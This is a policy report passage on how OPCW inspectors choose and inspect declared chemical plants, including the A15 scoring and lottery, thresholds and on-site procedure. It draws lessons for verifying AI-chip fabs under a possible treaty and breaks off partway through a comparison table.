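# Chemical weapons industry inspections as a model for verifying chip fabs

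## What chemical inspectors verify, and why chip fabs raise a similar problem

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), a treaty that took effect in 1997, bans chemical weapons and opens ordinary chemical plants to inspection. Its inspectors now monitor about 5,000 sites, most of them commercial factories, and make about 200 visits a year.

The experience of chemical weapons inspectors is relevant to a problem their treaty's drafters never considered. Advanced AI systems run on very large numbers of specialised chips, and under some proposals for international limits on AI, inspectors would visit the factories, called fabs, that make them. They might have to cover a few hundred commercial fabs, whose owners guard their methods closely. They could plan this work by nuclear or by chemical practice. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) repeatedly measures the material at a sensitive nuclear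 plant, while chemical inspectors visit a small sample of a very large population of plants, and most of their visits are short. The choice of model determines how many inspectors a chip treaty would need and how much assurance the other parties would get for the money.

### The treaty and its inspectorate

The preamble to the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* sets the aim of completely excluding the possibility that anyone will use chemical weapons. Each member state promises never to develop, produce, stockpile, transfer or use them, and to destroy any it has. The treaty had 193 member states at the end of 2024. Only four countries remain outside: Israel, which has signed but not ratified it, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan, which have not signed.

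The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) administers the treaty. Its permanent staff, the Technical Secretariat, receives governments' declarations about their chemical industries and sends out the inspectors.

The ban depends on what a chemical is for, not on a list of forbidden substances. Article II of the treaty counts any toxic chemical, and any ingredient for making one, as a chemical weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited", and requires the types and quantities to fit the stated purpose. The drafters needed this wording because some chemicals have both military and civilian uses. Armies used phosgene as a poison gas in the First World War, and manufacturers now use large amounts of it to make plastics. A tank of phosgene that is lawful at a polycarbonate plant would probably be a weapon at an artillery depot. An inspector who finds a toxic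 chemical therefore has to ask what it is for and whether the amount makes sense before concluding that there is a violation.

### Destroying weapons and watching industry

For most of its history, the OPCW has used the same inspectors for two jobs that otherwise have little in common. One was to watch governments destroy the weapons they had declared. A state with a stockpile had to report the stockpile's exact location and a detailed inventory, and could then move the weapons only to a destruction plant. Inspectors and on-site instruments monitored every storage and destruction site. The state had to file a plan 60 days before each annual round of destruction and certify completion within 30 days of finishing.

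When inspectors verify the destruction of declared weapons, they start from a known quantity and finish when it reaches zero. The United States, the last of eight declared possessors, reached zero in July 2023. States declared and destroyed 72,304 tons of chemical weapons, according to the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025). They also declared 97 production facilities, then destroyed 74 and converted 23 to peaceful work. Some destruction continues, mainly of old and abandoned munitions and of weapons that the former Syrian government hid. In August 2026 OPCW teams verified the destruction of 42 previously undeclared aerial bombs in Syria, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

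The inspectors' other job is to check that civilian chemical plants are not making weapons. This job has no end date, unlike destroying a stockpile, because a pesticide plant that complied last year may be making something else this year. Showing that a plant is not making weapons is also harder than showing that a numbered shell has been destroyed. Article VI of the treaty is the legal basis for these checks, so a routine visit to a declared plant is called an Article VI inspection. By the end of August 2025, the OPCW had carried out 4,891 industry inspections in more than 80 countries, and 3,518 weapons-related inspections.

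Those totals go back to 1997 and include the years when most of the stockpiles were still being destroyed. In 2024, after the last declared stockpile had been destroyed, only 13 percent of inspections were weapons-related. The OPCW's *Medium-Term Plan of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons 2025–2028* (2025) commits the organisation to a deeper focus on preventing chemical weapons from re-emerging, and it foresees a comprehensive review of how the OPCW verifies industry. A treaty on chip production would resemble this industrial part of the regime, because there would be no stockpile to destroy unless governments also agreed to scrap chips they already own.

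### Four classes of declared site

The treaty sorts industrial sites into four classes by what they make or handle. Three of the classes correspond to the treaty's lists of chemicals, called schedules.

Schedule 1 lists chemicals, such as the nerve agent sarin, that states developed or used mainly as weapons and that have little or no peaceful use. A country may still make small amounts for research, medicine or testing protective equipment. Every declared Schedule 1 facility is open to routine inspection, according to the text of a proposed American rule in vLex's *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations*.

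Schedule 2 covers chemicals that could be used to produce weapons but have some legitimate uses, and that industry does not make in large commercial quantities. A common example is thiodiglycol, which is used in inks and dyes but is also a precursor of sulfur mustard. *Regime for Schedule 2 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals*, which reproduces this part of the treaty on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, lists lower thresholds for more dangerous chemicals. The thresholds apply to processing and consumption as well as production. A site must be declared if it passed the threshold in any of the previous three calendar years or is expected to pass it in the next one, so a plant cannot escape the regime by pausing for a year.

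Schedule 3 covers chemicals with large commercial markets, such as phosgene. Only production counts when a government lists its plant sites, so a company does not have to be listed for buying and using up a Schedule 3 chemical.

The fourth class, other chemical production facilities (OCPFs), has no schedule. It covers plants that make unlisted "discrete organic chemicals", roughly most individual compounds of carbon, such as aspirin. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Regime for Other Chemical Production Facilities*, a copy of the treaty text, sets the general threshold at 200 tonnes a year for all such chemicals at a site together. The threshold is lower, at 30 tonnes a year of a single chemical at a single plant, if the chemical contains phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine. These are PSF chemicals in the treaty's shorthand, and they include the insecticide malathion, which contains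 both phosphorus and sulfur. The rule is stricter for them because nerve agents contain phosphorus, and usually fluorine or sulfur as well, so a plant with experience of these elements is closer to being able to make one. Sites that make only hydrocarbons or explosives are exempt.

Inspections cover factories that handle nothing on the lists because of their "versatile production capabilities", according to the UK government's guidance to companies (2016). An OCPF matters because of what its reactors and pipework could make, regardless of what they make now.

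The table lists the thresholds and the number of sites at the end of 2024, which the OPCW (2025) published in its annual report for that year.

| Class | Example | A state must declare a site above | The OPCW may inspect a site above | Declarable sites | Inspectable sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin | Any production, except research, medical or pharmaceutical synthesis under 100 g a year | Every declared facility | 28 | 28 |
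| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical (1 tonne for thiodiglycol) | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes a year | 457 | 229 |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene | 30 tonnes a year | 200 tonnes a year | 400 | 374 |
| OCPF | Aspirin; malathion | 200 tonnes a year in total, or 30 tonnes of one PSF chemical at one plant | 200 tonnes a year in total, or 200 tonnes of one PSF chemical at one plant | 4,617 | 4,441 |
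| All | | | | 5,502 | 5,072 |

The gap between declaration and inspection thresholds varies widely by class. The inspection threshold is ten times the declaration threshold for Schedule 2 and less than seven times for Schedule 3, while for most OCPFs the two are the same. *Thresholds*, by India's national authority for the treaty (NACWC), describes the tenfold ratio as general, but it applies only to Schedule 2. Only half of the declared Schedule 2 sites are large enough to inspect, compared with 94 percent of Schedule 3 sites and 96 percent of OCPFs. The 176 OCPFs that are declarable but not inspectable should all be PSF plants in the range between 30 and 200 tonnes.

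A wide gap between the declaration and inspection thresholds gives inspectors some warning. They can see which sites are growing towards the inspection threshold, and they have each site's address and owner on file before it becomes subject to inspection. The drawback is that companies that will never be inspected also have to file paperwork.

### What the numbers mean for an inspector

OCPFs account for 88 percent of all inspectable sites. Eighty states have at least one inspectable OCPF, while only 24 have an inspectable Schedule 2 site and 31 have an inspectable Schedule 3 site. Some factories fall under more than one class, so the number of separate locations is probably a little below 5,072. The set of sites also changes from year to year. Governments have 90 days after the end of each calendar year to report on their past activities and update their lists, which makes the deadline for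 2025 activities 31 March 2026 (OPCW 2026). Inspectors therefore plan each year's visits mostly from the previous year's information.

The large number of sites limits what inspectors can try to find out at each one. The treaty's drafters seem to have accepted this, because they set different aims for different classes of site. At a Schedule 2 site, inspectors must confirm that no Schedule 1 chemical is present, that the declared quantities are right, and that nobody has diverted Schedule 2 chemicals to a forbidden purpose. The plant must give them access to its records so that they can check the last two points. At an OCPF, inspectors check only that the site's activities match its declaration, and above all that it is not making any Schedule 1 chemical.

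Inspectors do not try to track quantities of chemicals through an OCPF, and the declarations would not allow it. A site reports its total output of discrete organic chemicals only in broad ranges: under 1,000 tonnes, 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes, or above 10,000 tonnes. A factory could double its output from 4,000 to 8,000 tonnes without changing its entry. Half a tonne of nerve agent would be a grave violation, but it would not show up in these figures. Inspectors have to find it by other means, such as equipment that does not fit the declared product or a chemical trace in a sample.

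### The nuclear alternative

A uranium enrichment plant takes in uranium that contains about 0.7 percent of the isotope uranium-235, and its centrifuges raise that share to between 3 and 5 percent for reactor fuel. The same type of machine could enrich uranium further, to the roughly 90 percent that suits a bomb. IAEA safeguards therefore aim to establish that no declared uranium has gone missing, that the operator has not enriched beyond the declared level, and that nobody has fed undeclared uranium into the plant. The agency's basic tool is material accountancy, which works like a stock check. Suppose a plant opens the year with 20 tonnes of uranium, receives 500 tonnes and ships 490. It should then hold 30 tonnes. If inspectors measure only 29.8 tonnes at the end of the year, 200 kilograms are unaccounted for, and the agency has to judge whether measurement error can explain the difference.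 The IAEA aims to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", the approximate amount at which a first bomb becomes possible, in time for other governments to react. For highly enriched uranium, it aims to detect the loss of 25 kilograms of uranium-235 within about one month. For low-enriched uranium, which would need more work before it could go into a weapon, the goal is 75 kilograms within about one year. At 4 percent enrichment, 75 kilograms of uranium-235 corresponds to some 1.9 tonnes of uranium, a little more than one standard shipping cylinder holds. Seals and cameras help to cover the time between visits.

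The method works because enrichment sorts uranium atoms without changing them, so all the uranium that enters a plant must either leave it or still be there. A chemical plant, by contrast, makes new molecules out of common ingredients, and a hidden batch of nerve agent need not cause a discrepancy in anyone's accounts. This is one reason the OPCW could not simply have copied the IAEA, and the large number of chemical plants is another.

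### Fabs

A fab is a factory that makes semiconductor chips by building up electronic circuits, layer by layer, on thin discs of silicon called wafers. An advanced chip takes hundreds of steps and about three months to make. A standard wafer, 300 millimetres across, has room for around 60 AI processors of the largest size. Other plants usually do the final packaging, which joins each processor to its memory. To verify a treaty that limited AI chips, inspectors would need to know how many wafers a fab starts each month, which designs it prints on them, how many working chips result, and who receives them. Even a small share of the output matters. If a hypothetical fab that starts 20,000 wafers a month for phone processors secretly used 2 percent of them for AI processors, and two thirds of those chips worked, it would make about 16,000 undeclared AI processors every month.

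A fab inspector is therefore in a similar position to an OCPF inspector in several respects. Almost everything the fab does is lawful. The concern is what its equipment could make, since an advanced production line can make AI processors as readily as phone processors if it has the right masks (the stencils that carry the design). The owner has good commercial reasons to keep the details from visitors. The sites belong to many companies in many countries, most of which will never have considered breaking the treaty.

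The comparison is weaker for counting. Wafers are separate objects, and a modern fab's own software tracks each one through every step, because a single wafer of advanced chips is worth thousands of dollars. Something like material accountancy is therefore conceivable at a fab, but not at an aspirin plant. Counting wafers would still not be enough. An instrument can measure the enrichment of a uranium sample, but to tell one chip design from another, an inspector would need to see the finished chip, the masks or the design files, which are among the things a company least wants to show.

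A chip treaty would also have to set its own significant quantity, and the choice between the two models depends heavily on that number. Suppose governments worried about a secret stock of 100,000 AI processors. The hypothetical fab would need a little over six months to make that many, and one visit a year on a random date would have a roughly even chance of falling within that period. If 10,000 processors were enough to cause alarm, the fab could make them in under three weeks, and a yearly visit would have about a one in twenty chance of falling within that time.

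## Choosing which plants to visit

The OPCW visited 137 OCPFs in 2024, while 4,441 were open to inspection, so it needs some way of picking them.

The treaty requires the Technical Secretariat to select OCPFs at random but lets three factors affect the odds: a fair geographical spread of visits, the information the Secretariat holds about each site, and proposals from member states. Random selection helps an inspectorate that depends on governments' goodwill, because a visit does not imply that anyone suspects the owner, and no owner can be sure of avoiding one.

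The OPCW has changed the lottery several times. *Data Analytics and the CWC* (Gulay and Forman, 2015) describes the first version, which dates from 2000. A computer drew a state, with each state equally likely, and then drew a plant within that state. If 80 states were eligible, the only plant in a small country had a 1 in 80 chance on every draw, while a plant in a country with 400 of them had a 1 in 32,000 chance. From 2008, the OPCW dropped the separate draw for states and gave each plant its own probability, based on how many plants the country had and how relevant the plant looked.

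Member states still wanted more visits to go to the plants that matter most to the treaty. The two ambassadors who led the talks recommended better targeting without asking governments to declare anything more. The OPCW's *Initiative by the Director-General on a Methodology* (2011) sets out the resulting method, which has applied to inspections since January 2012, with some changes in 2019. The method leaves out the states' own proposals because the states have not agreed how these should count, so the OPCW treats it as an interim measure, as it did the previous one.

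### The A15 score

The Secretariat first gives every OCPF a number, the A15 score, to estimate how relevant the site is to the treaty's purpose:

A15 = N^1.5 × M × G × P × A

| Factor | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| N | Production units at the site that make unlisted organic chemicals | The number of units (the formula raises it to the power 1.5) |
| M | The site's total output | 3 for 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes a year; 1 for less or more than that |
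| G | The main group of products | 1, 3 or 7 |
| P | Units that make PSF chemicals (those with phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine) | 7 if there is at least one; 1 if there is none |
| A | Time since the last inspection | 1 if there was none in the past ten years; otherwise the number of years since, divided by ten |

A hypothetical pesticide site has four production units, one of which makes a phosphorus compound. It produces 5,000 tonnes a year in total and has never been inspected. Four to the power 1.5 is 8, so the site scores 8 × 3 × 7 × 7 × 1 = 1,176. A second hypothetical site has a single unit that makes 50,000 tonnes a year of a simple alcohol. Its factors are all 1, so it scores 1.

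The factors are meant to reflect how easily a plant could be misused. A site with many units can switch between products more easily, and the power of 1.5 means doubling the number of units nearly triples the score. Medium-sized producers score higher than the largest ones, presumably because a plant with a huge output tends to run one fixed process around the clock and would be hard to convert. The product groups come from the United Nations' trade classification. Pesticides, medicines and compounds that join carbon to elements such as sulfur or phosphorus get a 7, most plastics a 3, and alcohols, soaps and fertilisers a 1. The OPCW reset these values in 2011 to make the scores better match what inspectors had seen at plants.

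In its later reviews, the OPCW counts a score of 100 or more as high relevance and a score below 10 as low. A site with a single unit can reach the high group, depending on its products. For example, a one-unit pesticide site with medium output scores 147 if it makes a phosphorus compound and 21 if it doesn't. A site with only soap or alcohol units and output outside the medium range would need 22 units to pass 100.

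All of this information comes from governments' declarations or the OPCW's calendar. The score does not reflect the equipment in the building, who owns it, or what inspectors found on an earlier visit. It also depends on honest declarations. If the owner of the four-unit pesticide site left out the phosphorus compound, the site's score would fall from 1,176 to 168. Innocent mistakes also waste visits. According to the OPCW, three of the 137 OCPF inspections in 2024 were at sites that turned out not to be inspectable.

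### Four pools

The Secretariat uses the score mainly to sort plants into pools. Within each state, it ranks the OCPFs it has never inspected and puts the highest-scoring third in pool A, the middle third in pool B and the lowest third in pool C. It then merges the A pools of all states into one worldwide pool A, and does the same for B and C. Plants it has already inspected go into pool D.

Each year the Director-General decides how many visits to set aside for repeats from pool D. The share was 5 percent from 2005 to 2011 and had reached 20 percent by 2015. Of the remaining visits, 85 percent go to pool A, 10 percent to pool B and 5 percent to pool C. Gulay and Forman report that in 2015 the OPCW budgeted for 169 OCPF inspections and reserved 34 for repeats. That left 135 first visits, of which about 115 went to pool A, 13 or 14 to pool B and 7 to pool C. Since the three pools are of similar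 size, an average plant in pool A was roughly 17 times as likely to be visited as one in pool C. The OPCW keeps some visits for the lower pools so that the chance of inspection still deters owners there.

The thirds are relative to each state. A plant that scores 20 may be in pool A if its country's other plants make low-scoring products such as soap, and a plant that scores 100 may be in pool B if its country has many high-scoring pesticide plants. The Secretariat rounds the size of a state's pool A to the nearest whole number, pool B up and pool C down. If a state has only one unvisited plant, that plant is therefore in pool B, whatever its score.

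Mixed sites fall under more than one class of the treaty. If inspectors have visited a factory because it makes a Schedule 3 chemical, and the factory also counts as an OCPF, the lottery treats it as already inspected. This rule dates from 2014, and the OPCW still applied it in 2024. The factory stays eligible, but in the pool for repeat inspections, so inspectors should return to it less often.

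### From points to odds

Within each pool, a plant's chance on any draw has two halves, one geographic and one technical.

For the geographic half, each state gets points equal to 1 plus half the square root of the number of its plants in the pool. A state with 100 plants gets 1 + 10/2 = 6 points, and a state with 4 plants gets 1 + 2/2 = 2 points. The points are divided equally among the state's plants, so each plant gets 0.06 points in the large state and 0.5 in the small one. This gives a plant in the small state more than eight times the geographic chance of a plant in the large one. The original lottery, under the method of 2000, favored plants in states with few plants even more strongly. The sole plant in one country had 400 times the chance of a plant in a country with 400, whereas the ratio under the current points is about 55.

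The technical half works in a similar way. Each state gets points equal to 1 plus half the square root of the sum of the A15 scores of its plants in the pool, and its plants share these points in proportion to their scores. The computer then divides each plant's points of each kind by the pool's total for that kind and averages the two fractions.

An invented pool of two states illustrates the effect. The large state has 100 plants whose scores total 10,000, so it gets 6 geographic and 51 technical points. The small state has four plants with scores of 1, 3, 3 and 9, which total 16, so it gets 2 geographic and 3 technical points. The large state therefore has 6 of the 8 geographic points and 51 of the 54 technical points.

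| Plant | A15 score | Geographic share | Technical share | Chance per draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large state | 1 | 0.75% | 0.01% | 0.38% |
| Large state | 21 | 0.75% | 0.20% | 0.47% |
| Large state | 147 | 0.75% | 1.39% | 1.07% |
| Large state | 1,176 | 0.75% | 11.11% | 5.93% |
| Small state | 1 | 6.25% | 0.35% | 3.30% |
| Small state | 9 | 6.25% | 3.13% | 4.69% |

Inside the large state, a plant with 1,176 times the score of another has about 16 times the chance of a visit. The score matters much less at the low end of the scale, where going from 1 to 21 raises the chance by only a quarter. Which state a plant is in can matter more than its score. The small state's least relevant plant, with a score of 1, is three times as likely to get a visit as the large state's plant with a score of 147.

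The example exaggerates the range of scores, because the division into thirds would normally put scores of 1 and 1,176 from the same country in different pools. Real pools also contain far more than two states. A state's expected number of visits is its chance per draw in each pool times the number of draws from that pool, added up across the pools. A state with a 5 percent chance per draw in pool A, for instance, could have expected about six of the 115 visits from that pool in 2015.

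The draw takes place in late October or early November of the year before the inspections. Staff check the declarations, run several simulations, correct errors and then freeze the data. The Director-General runs the program that makes the official selection. Because declarations lag behind production, a visit in December 2022 could be based on what a plant produced in 2020.

### The cap on visits to one state

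Whichever plants the lottery selects, the treaty limits the visits that any one state must accept in a year to three plus 5 percent of the number of its declared Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs, with a maximum of 20. No OCPF may receive more than two visits in a year.

A state with 20 such sites can get at most 4 visits a year, or one for every five sites. With 100 sites the limit is 8. The limit reaches its ceiling of 20 at 340 sites, so a state with 1,000 sites gets at most one visit for every fifty. The ceiling protects states with large industries from what they might see as an unfair burden, but most of the plants are in those states.

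When the computer picks more plants in a state than the cap allows, the OPCW moves the surplus visits to other states, following the order of the draw. The OPCW's *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2023) shows this effect in the selection for 2022. Before the cap was applied, the number of plants picked in each state had a correlation of 0.98 with the number of inspectable plants there, where 1 would be an exact straight-line relationship. After the cap, the correlation fell to 0.89. Asian states had 59 percent of the inspectable OCPFs and 51 percent of the planned visits, while Eastern Europe and Latin America together had 9 percent of the plants and 16 percent of the visits. Chance still plays a large part for states with a medium number of plants. Those with 105 to 160 could expect between two and nine visits that year.

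### How well the lottery targets relevant plants

The OPCW reviews the method's performance every year. Member states judge it partly on relevance and partly on geography. Under guidelines from 2011, at least half, and if possible 60 percent, of the states with inspectable sites of any class should receive a visit each year. No state should go much more than eight years without one, and sites that have never been inspected should take priority.

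The table below draws on the 2023 review and three earlier ones, the OPCW's *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2019, 2020 and 2022). High relevance means an A15 score of at least 100.

| Inspection year | High-relevance plants as a share of inspectable OCPFs | Share of OCPF visits to high-relevance plants | States with an OCPF visit | Share of eligible states with a visit of any class |
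|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 16% | 26% | 40 | Not given |
| 2019 | 16% | 31% | 37 | 52% |
| 2021 (planned) | 22% | 37% | 40 | 56% |
| 2022 (planned) | 22% | 40% | 41 | 53% |

The last two rows describe plans. The pandemic cut the actual number of OCPF inspections to 38 in 2021. The 2022 figures come from a list of 162 plants, although that year's budget covered only 110.

The lottery favours relevant plants. In the 2022 selection, a high-relevance plant was about 2.4 times as likely to be on the list as any other plant. That advantage is modest, given that the scores of two sites can differ a thousandfold. The OPCW had hoped for more, and in 2011 it expected 54 percent of visits to go to plants scoring 100 or above.

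Nearly all of the advantage comes from the pools. Within a pool, as the OPCW acknowledges, the score has little effect on which plants get a visit. In 2022, high-relevance plants made up 37 percent of pool A and got 42 percent of its planned visits, slightly more than a plain draw would have given them. Low-relevance plants, those scoring below 10, made up 14 percent of the pool and got 25 percent of the visits. Plants in between made up 49 percent of the pool and got 33 percent of the visits. A low-relevance plant in pool A was therefore more likely to get a visit than a high-relevance one.

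The formula explains most of this. Half of each plant's chance is geographic and doesn't depend on its score. The square roots shrink the differences between states, so if one state's plants have a hundred times the combined score of another's, it gets roughly ten times the technical points, or less. A plant's score also helps it only against other plants in the same country, because they share the state's total. Small states with a handful of unvisited plants do well under these rules. Their remaining plants often have low scores, but the best of them still go into pool A because the thirds are relative. There they have the same advantage as the small state's plants in the two-state example. The cap also helps small states by moving visits out of the largest ones.

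The OPCW could make the score count for more, but no setting of the formula can favor high-scoring plants, keep a deterrent at low-scoring ones and reach enough states all at once. For example, the points could decide only how many visits each state gets, with plants within the state then chosen by score alone. In the two-state example, the chance of choosing the plant scoring 1,176 would rise from 5.9 to about 10 percent per draw. The chance for the large state's plant scoring 1 would fall to about 1 in 12,000, which would nearly remove the deterrent there. The four low-scoring plants in the small state would together still get the same number of visits. To change that, the OPCW would have to send fewer inspectors to small states, and it already struggles to reach 60 percent of eligible states in a year.

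In its review of the 2019 selection, the OPCW wrote that the method only partially achieved its goals, and that the probability calculation should be changed to favour the most relevant plants within each pool. In its review of the 2022 selection, it concluded that the method achieved its goals, but again found that the score had a weak effect within the pools. The evidence had improved a little since 2019, when high-relevance plants made up 35 percent of pool A and 34.5 percent of the visits from it, and so had no advantage.

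### Running out of unvisited plants

The method also gives priority to plants that have never been visited, which is a growing problem because most countries have almost none left. According to the 2023 review, three-quarters of the 79 states with inspectable sites had no or almost no unvisited OCPFs. Another 15 would run out or nearly run out within a few years, leaving only four or five states with large numbers.

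When only those states remain in pools A, B and C, the cap will limit first visits to 20 a year in each state, or at most 100 in total. Repeat visits and Schedule 3 inspections in these states count towards the same cap. In 2022, the state with the most unvisited plants may have had as many as 350 in each of the three pools. At 20 visits a year, inspectors would need more than fifty years to visit them all once.

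As unvisited plants run out, inspections also reach fewer countries. The number of states with an OCPF inspection fell from 47 in 2016 to 37 in 2019, as fewer countries had plants left in the first three pools, but it was still above the 32 that the OPCW had expected when it adopted the method. A country whose plants have all been visited can be selected only through pool D, so the share of inspections that are repeat visits partly determines how many countries are inspected.

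Some governments objected that inspectors kept returning to the same plants. In 2019, according to the OPCW (2021), member states discussed the frequency of OCPF inspections and a proposal by Argentina on how the OPCW applied the method. The OPCW changed the method that year. According to its reviews, the changes made a recently inspected plant less likely to be selected again soon, and the average gap between visits to the same plant rose markedly from 2020. The 2020 plan covered 46 states, nine more than the year before. The OPCW warned at the time that the increase would probably not last, and the 2021 and 2022 plans covered only 40 and 41 states.

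Inspections also reduce the number of high-scoring plants. Factor A cuts a plant's score to a tenth in the year after a visit, and the score takes ten years to recover. The one-unit pesticide site that scored 147 before its inspection scores about 15 a year later and no longer counts as highly relevant, although the plant itself hasn't changed. The share of high-relevance plants in any year therefore partly reflects where inspectors have recently been. The OPCW says the shrinking supply of unvisited high-scoring plants is one reason the results vary from year to year.

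### Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 sites

The OPCW relies much less on chance for Schedule 2 sites. The treaty calls for an initial inspection of each inspectable site and bases the frequency of later visits on the assessed risk from the chemicals, the features of the site and the work done there. With 229 inspectable sites and 42 visits in 2024, the OPCW can return to a Schedule 2 site far more often than to an OCPF.

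The OPCW selects Schedule 3 sites for inspection by a weighted random draw under a 1999 decision, and it has already run into the problem with these sites that it is approaching with OCPFs. The OPCW's *Updated Assessment of a Methodology* (2013) covers 412 inspectable Schedule 3 sites in 34 states, with nearly half of the sites in one state. Inspectors had already visited every site in 25 of the 34 states, and fewer than 20 of the 154 unvisited sites were outside the state with the most sites.

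The OPCW was then planning 29 Schedule 3 visits a year, 20 of them first visits. Under that plan, all 20 first visits would soon have gone to the same state. Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs share one cap, which was 20 for that state, so inspectors could not have visited any of its many OCPFs. Making more repeat visits elsewhere was a poor substitute, because a country with only one Schedule 3 site might have had that site inspected more than once in three years. The OPCW recommended cutting the total to 19 visits a year. Its budget provided for that number by 2015, and it made 10 visits in 2024.

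### Reform and artificial intelligence

In 2024, member states again discussed how well OCPF selection works, and how the OPCW assesses risk at Schedule 2 sites. The lottery is still based on the 2011 method, as amended in 2019.

The most recent proposals concern the data on plants more than the draw that selects them. A working group of the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board spent 2025 studying how the organisation could use AI, and its conclusions appear in the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The group found that the Secretariat lacks the structured, machine-readable data needed to spot inconsistencies and trends in declarations. Nearly a third of the roughly 90 governments that submit declarations use non-standard formats, some handwritten, and staff have to type in the contents. The group recommended an AI system to extract the data, with experts checking the results, and suggested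 that AI could also flag anomalies and produce risk assessments for planning inspections.

None of the group's 16 recommendations would replace the lottery or the A15 score. Better data could still improve the selection, for instance if software flagged a plant that had stopped declaring a phosphorus compound it used to make. But a more accurate score would feed into the same formula, and within each pool it would have little influence on which plants inspectors visit unless the member states also agreed to change the weights.

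## Checking declarations and inspecting a plant

In an OCPF inspection, inspectors compare a factory with the short entry about it in its government's annual declaration. They also look for any sign that the factory makes a Schedule 1 chemical. Suppose the lottery picks the hypothetical pesticide site described earlier, which has four production units, one of which makes a phosphorus compound.

### The declaration

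The company sends its figures to its country's national authority, the government office responsible for the treaty, which submits one declaration to the OPCW for the whole country. The British authority collects information from about 350 organisations a year, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). In 2025, 66 of them declared production of unlisted organic chemicals. Many of the others only contribute to national totals for Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemicals.

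The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Verification Annex Part IX* requires little information about an OCPF. The pesticide site's entry would give its name, owner and address, a code for its main products, the approximate number of plants (four), and a total output of between 1,000 and 10,000 tonnes. It would also report that one plant makes PSF chemicals and give that plant's output range. It would not name any chemicals or describe any equipment. Inspectors therefore know little or nothing about a site's processes before they arrive, according to the UK government's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*.

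Schedule 2 sites have to declare far more. For each chemical above the threshold, the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Verification Annex Part VII* requires the government to declare how much the site produced, processed, consumed, imported and exported, and for what purpose. The government must also give each plant's capacity and exact location, and state whether the plant is dedicated to the chemical or can make several products. It has to declare planned activities at least 60 days before the year begins, and any later addition at least five days before work starts. OCPF declarations cover only the past year, so if the pesticide company started a new product line in January, its government could wait almost 15 months before reporting it.

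Many governments file late. By March 2026, 101 had declared their activities for 2024, but only 76 of them had met the March 2025 deadline, according to the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026). The number that filed on time fell to 72 for the 2025 declarations. Belgium's declaration for 2024 was one day late, which makes no difference to a lottery held in the autumn, but Kuwait's was almost a year late and missed that autumn's lottery. Even so, governments updated the entries for 99.5 percent of declarable OCPFs in 2024, which left only about 23 plants with old information.

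### Notice and arrival

The OPCW must notify the government at least 120 hours before its inspectors reach an OCPF. The notification names the site, the inspectors and the airport where they will land, and the government has one hour to acknowledge it. The pesticide company then has about five days to collect its records and make sure the right staff are available, but a company with something to hide could use that time to clean its equipment. In 2024, member states discussed lengthening the notice period.

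Each government prepares companies for inspection in its own way. In the United States, officials ask the owner to consent to the inspection and seek a warrant if the owner refuses, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *CWC Industry Inspection Preparation Handbook*. If the company wants help, officials arrive before the inspectors and go through the records with its staff.

The team usually has two to four inspectors. At the airport, officials check their passports and compare their equipment with a list that the member states have approved. The officials can turn away an item that doesn't match its description. The government must then help the team reach the site within 12 hours of landing. Its escorts may watch everything the inspectors do. In Britain, the escorts are normally two civil servants and a technical adviser from the defence laboratory at Porton Down.

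### At the plant

The visit starts with a briefing by the company, which may last up to three hours, although the UK government says one hour is usually enough. The company explains the site's layout, products and hazards, and mentions anything it wants to keep confidential. The inspectors then agree on a plan with the company.

The treaty allows 24 hours for the inspection, not counting the briefing, unless the government agrees to an extension. Inspectors could ask to work through the night, but in Britain they try to keep to the site's normal hours. If the briefing ends at 11 a.m. and the site operates from nine to five, the team has about eight working hours before the 24 hours end the next day.

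Inspectors concentrate on the plants that make the declared chemicals, especially PSF plants. According to the British guide, they also typically ask to see control rooms, disused plants, waste treatment, workshops, laboratories, warehouses and first-aid rooms. Companies should be ready to answer questions about what their reactors are made of, how they filter the air, whether they have vapour detectors and which medicines they keep.

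These details can show whether a site handles something more dangerous than it has declared, but inspectors have to judge them in context. Atropine, for example, is an antidote to nerve agents. Many phosphorus-based insecticides affect the body in the same way as nerve agents, so a stock of atropine would be a sensible precaution at the pesticide site but would need an explanation at a soap factory.

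Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors may not operate any equipment, so they ask staff to do it. Staff or officials also take any photographs the inspectors request. Inspectors can interview any employee, but only with a government representative present. The representative may object that a question is irrelevant. If the team leader disagrees, the inspectors put the question in writing, and they can record a refusal to answer in their report.

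At an OCPF, the treaty allows inspectors to see records only where they and the government agree that this would help. *Chemical Industry Inspections*, a training manual for escorts by India's National Authority, describes such a visit as "usually in the nature of a site tour". Inspections in Britain are more thorough. After the tour, inspectors compare the declaration with production logs, invoices and stock records for the previous calendar year. At the pesticide site, they would add up the output of the four units and check that the total falls between 1,000 and 10,000 tonnes.

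At a Schedule 2 site, where access to records is compulsory, inspectors usually go through three years of them. They draw up a mass balance, a simple form of material accountancy for one chemical. Suppose a dye company starts the year with 5 tonnes of thiodiglycol and buys 40. It uses 38 tonnes to make dye, sells 3 and disposes of 1 as waste. It should have 3 tonnes left, and inspectors can check the tank. The 38 tonnes are harder to verify because the chemical no longer exists in its original form. Inspectors have to judge from production records whether the declared amount of dye would have used that much.

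### What inspectors have to establish

The table below compares the four classes. Notice periods end when the team arrives at the site, except for Schedule 1, where they end when the team enters the country.

| Class | Minimum notice | Time limit | What inspectors have to establish | Facility agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 24 hours | None in the treaty | Declared quantities are right and within the permitted limits; at most sites, also that there is no undeclared Schedule 1 production and no diversion | Required |
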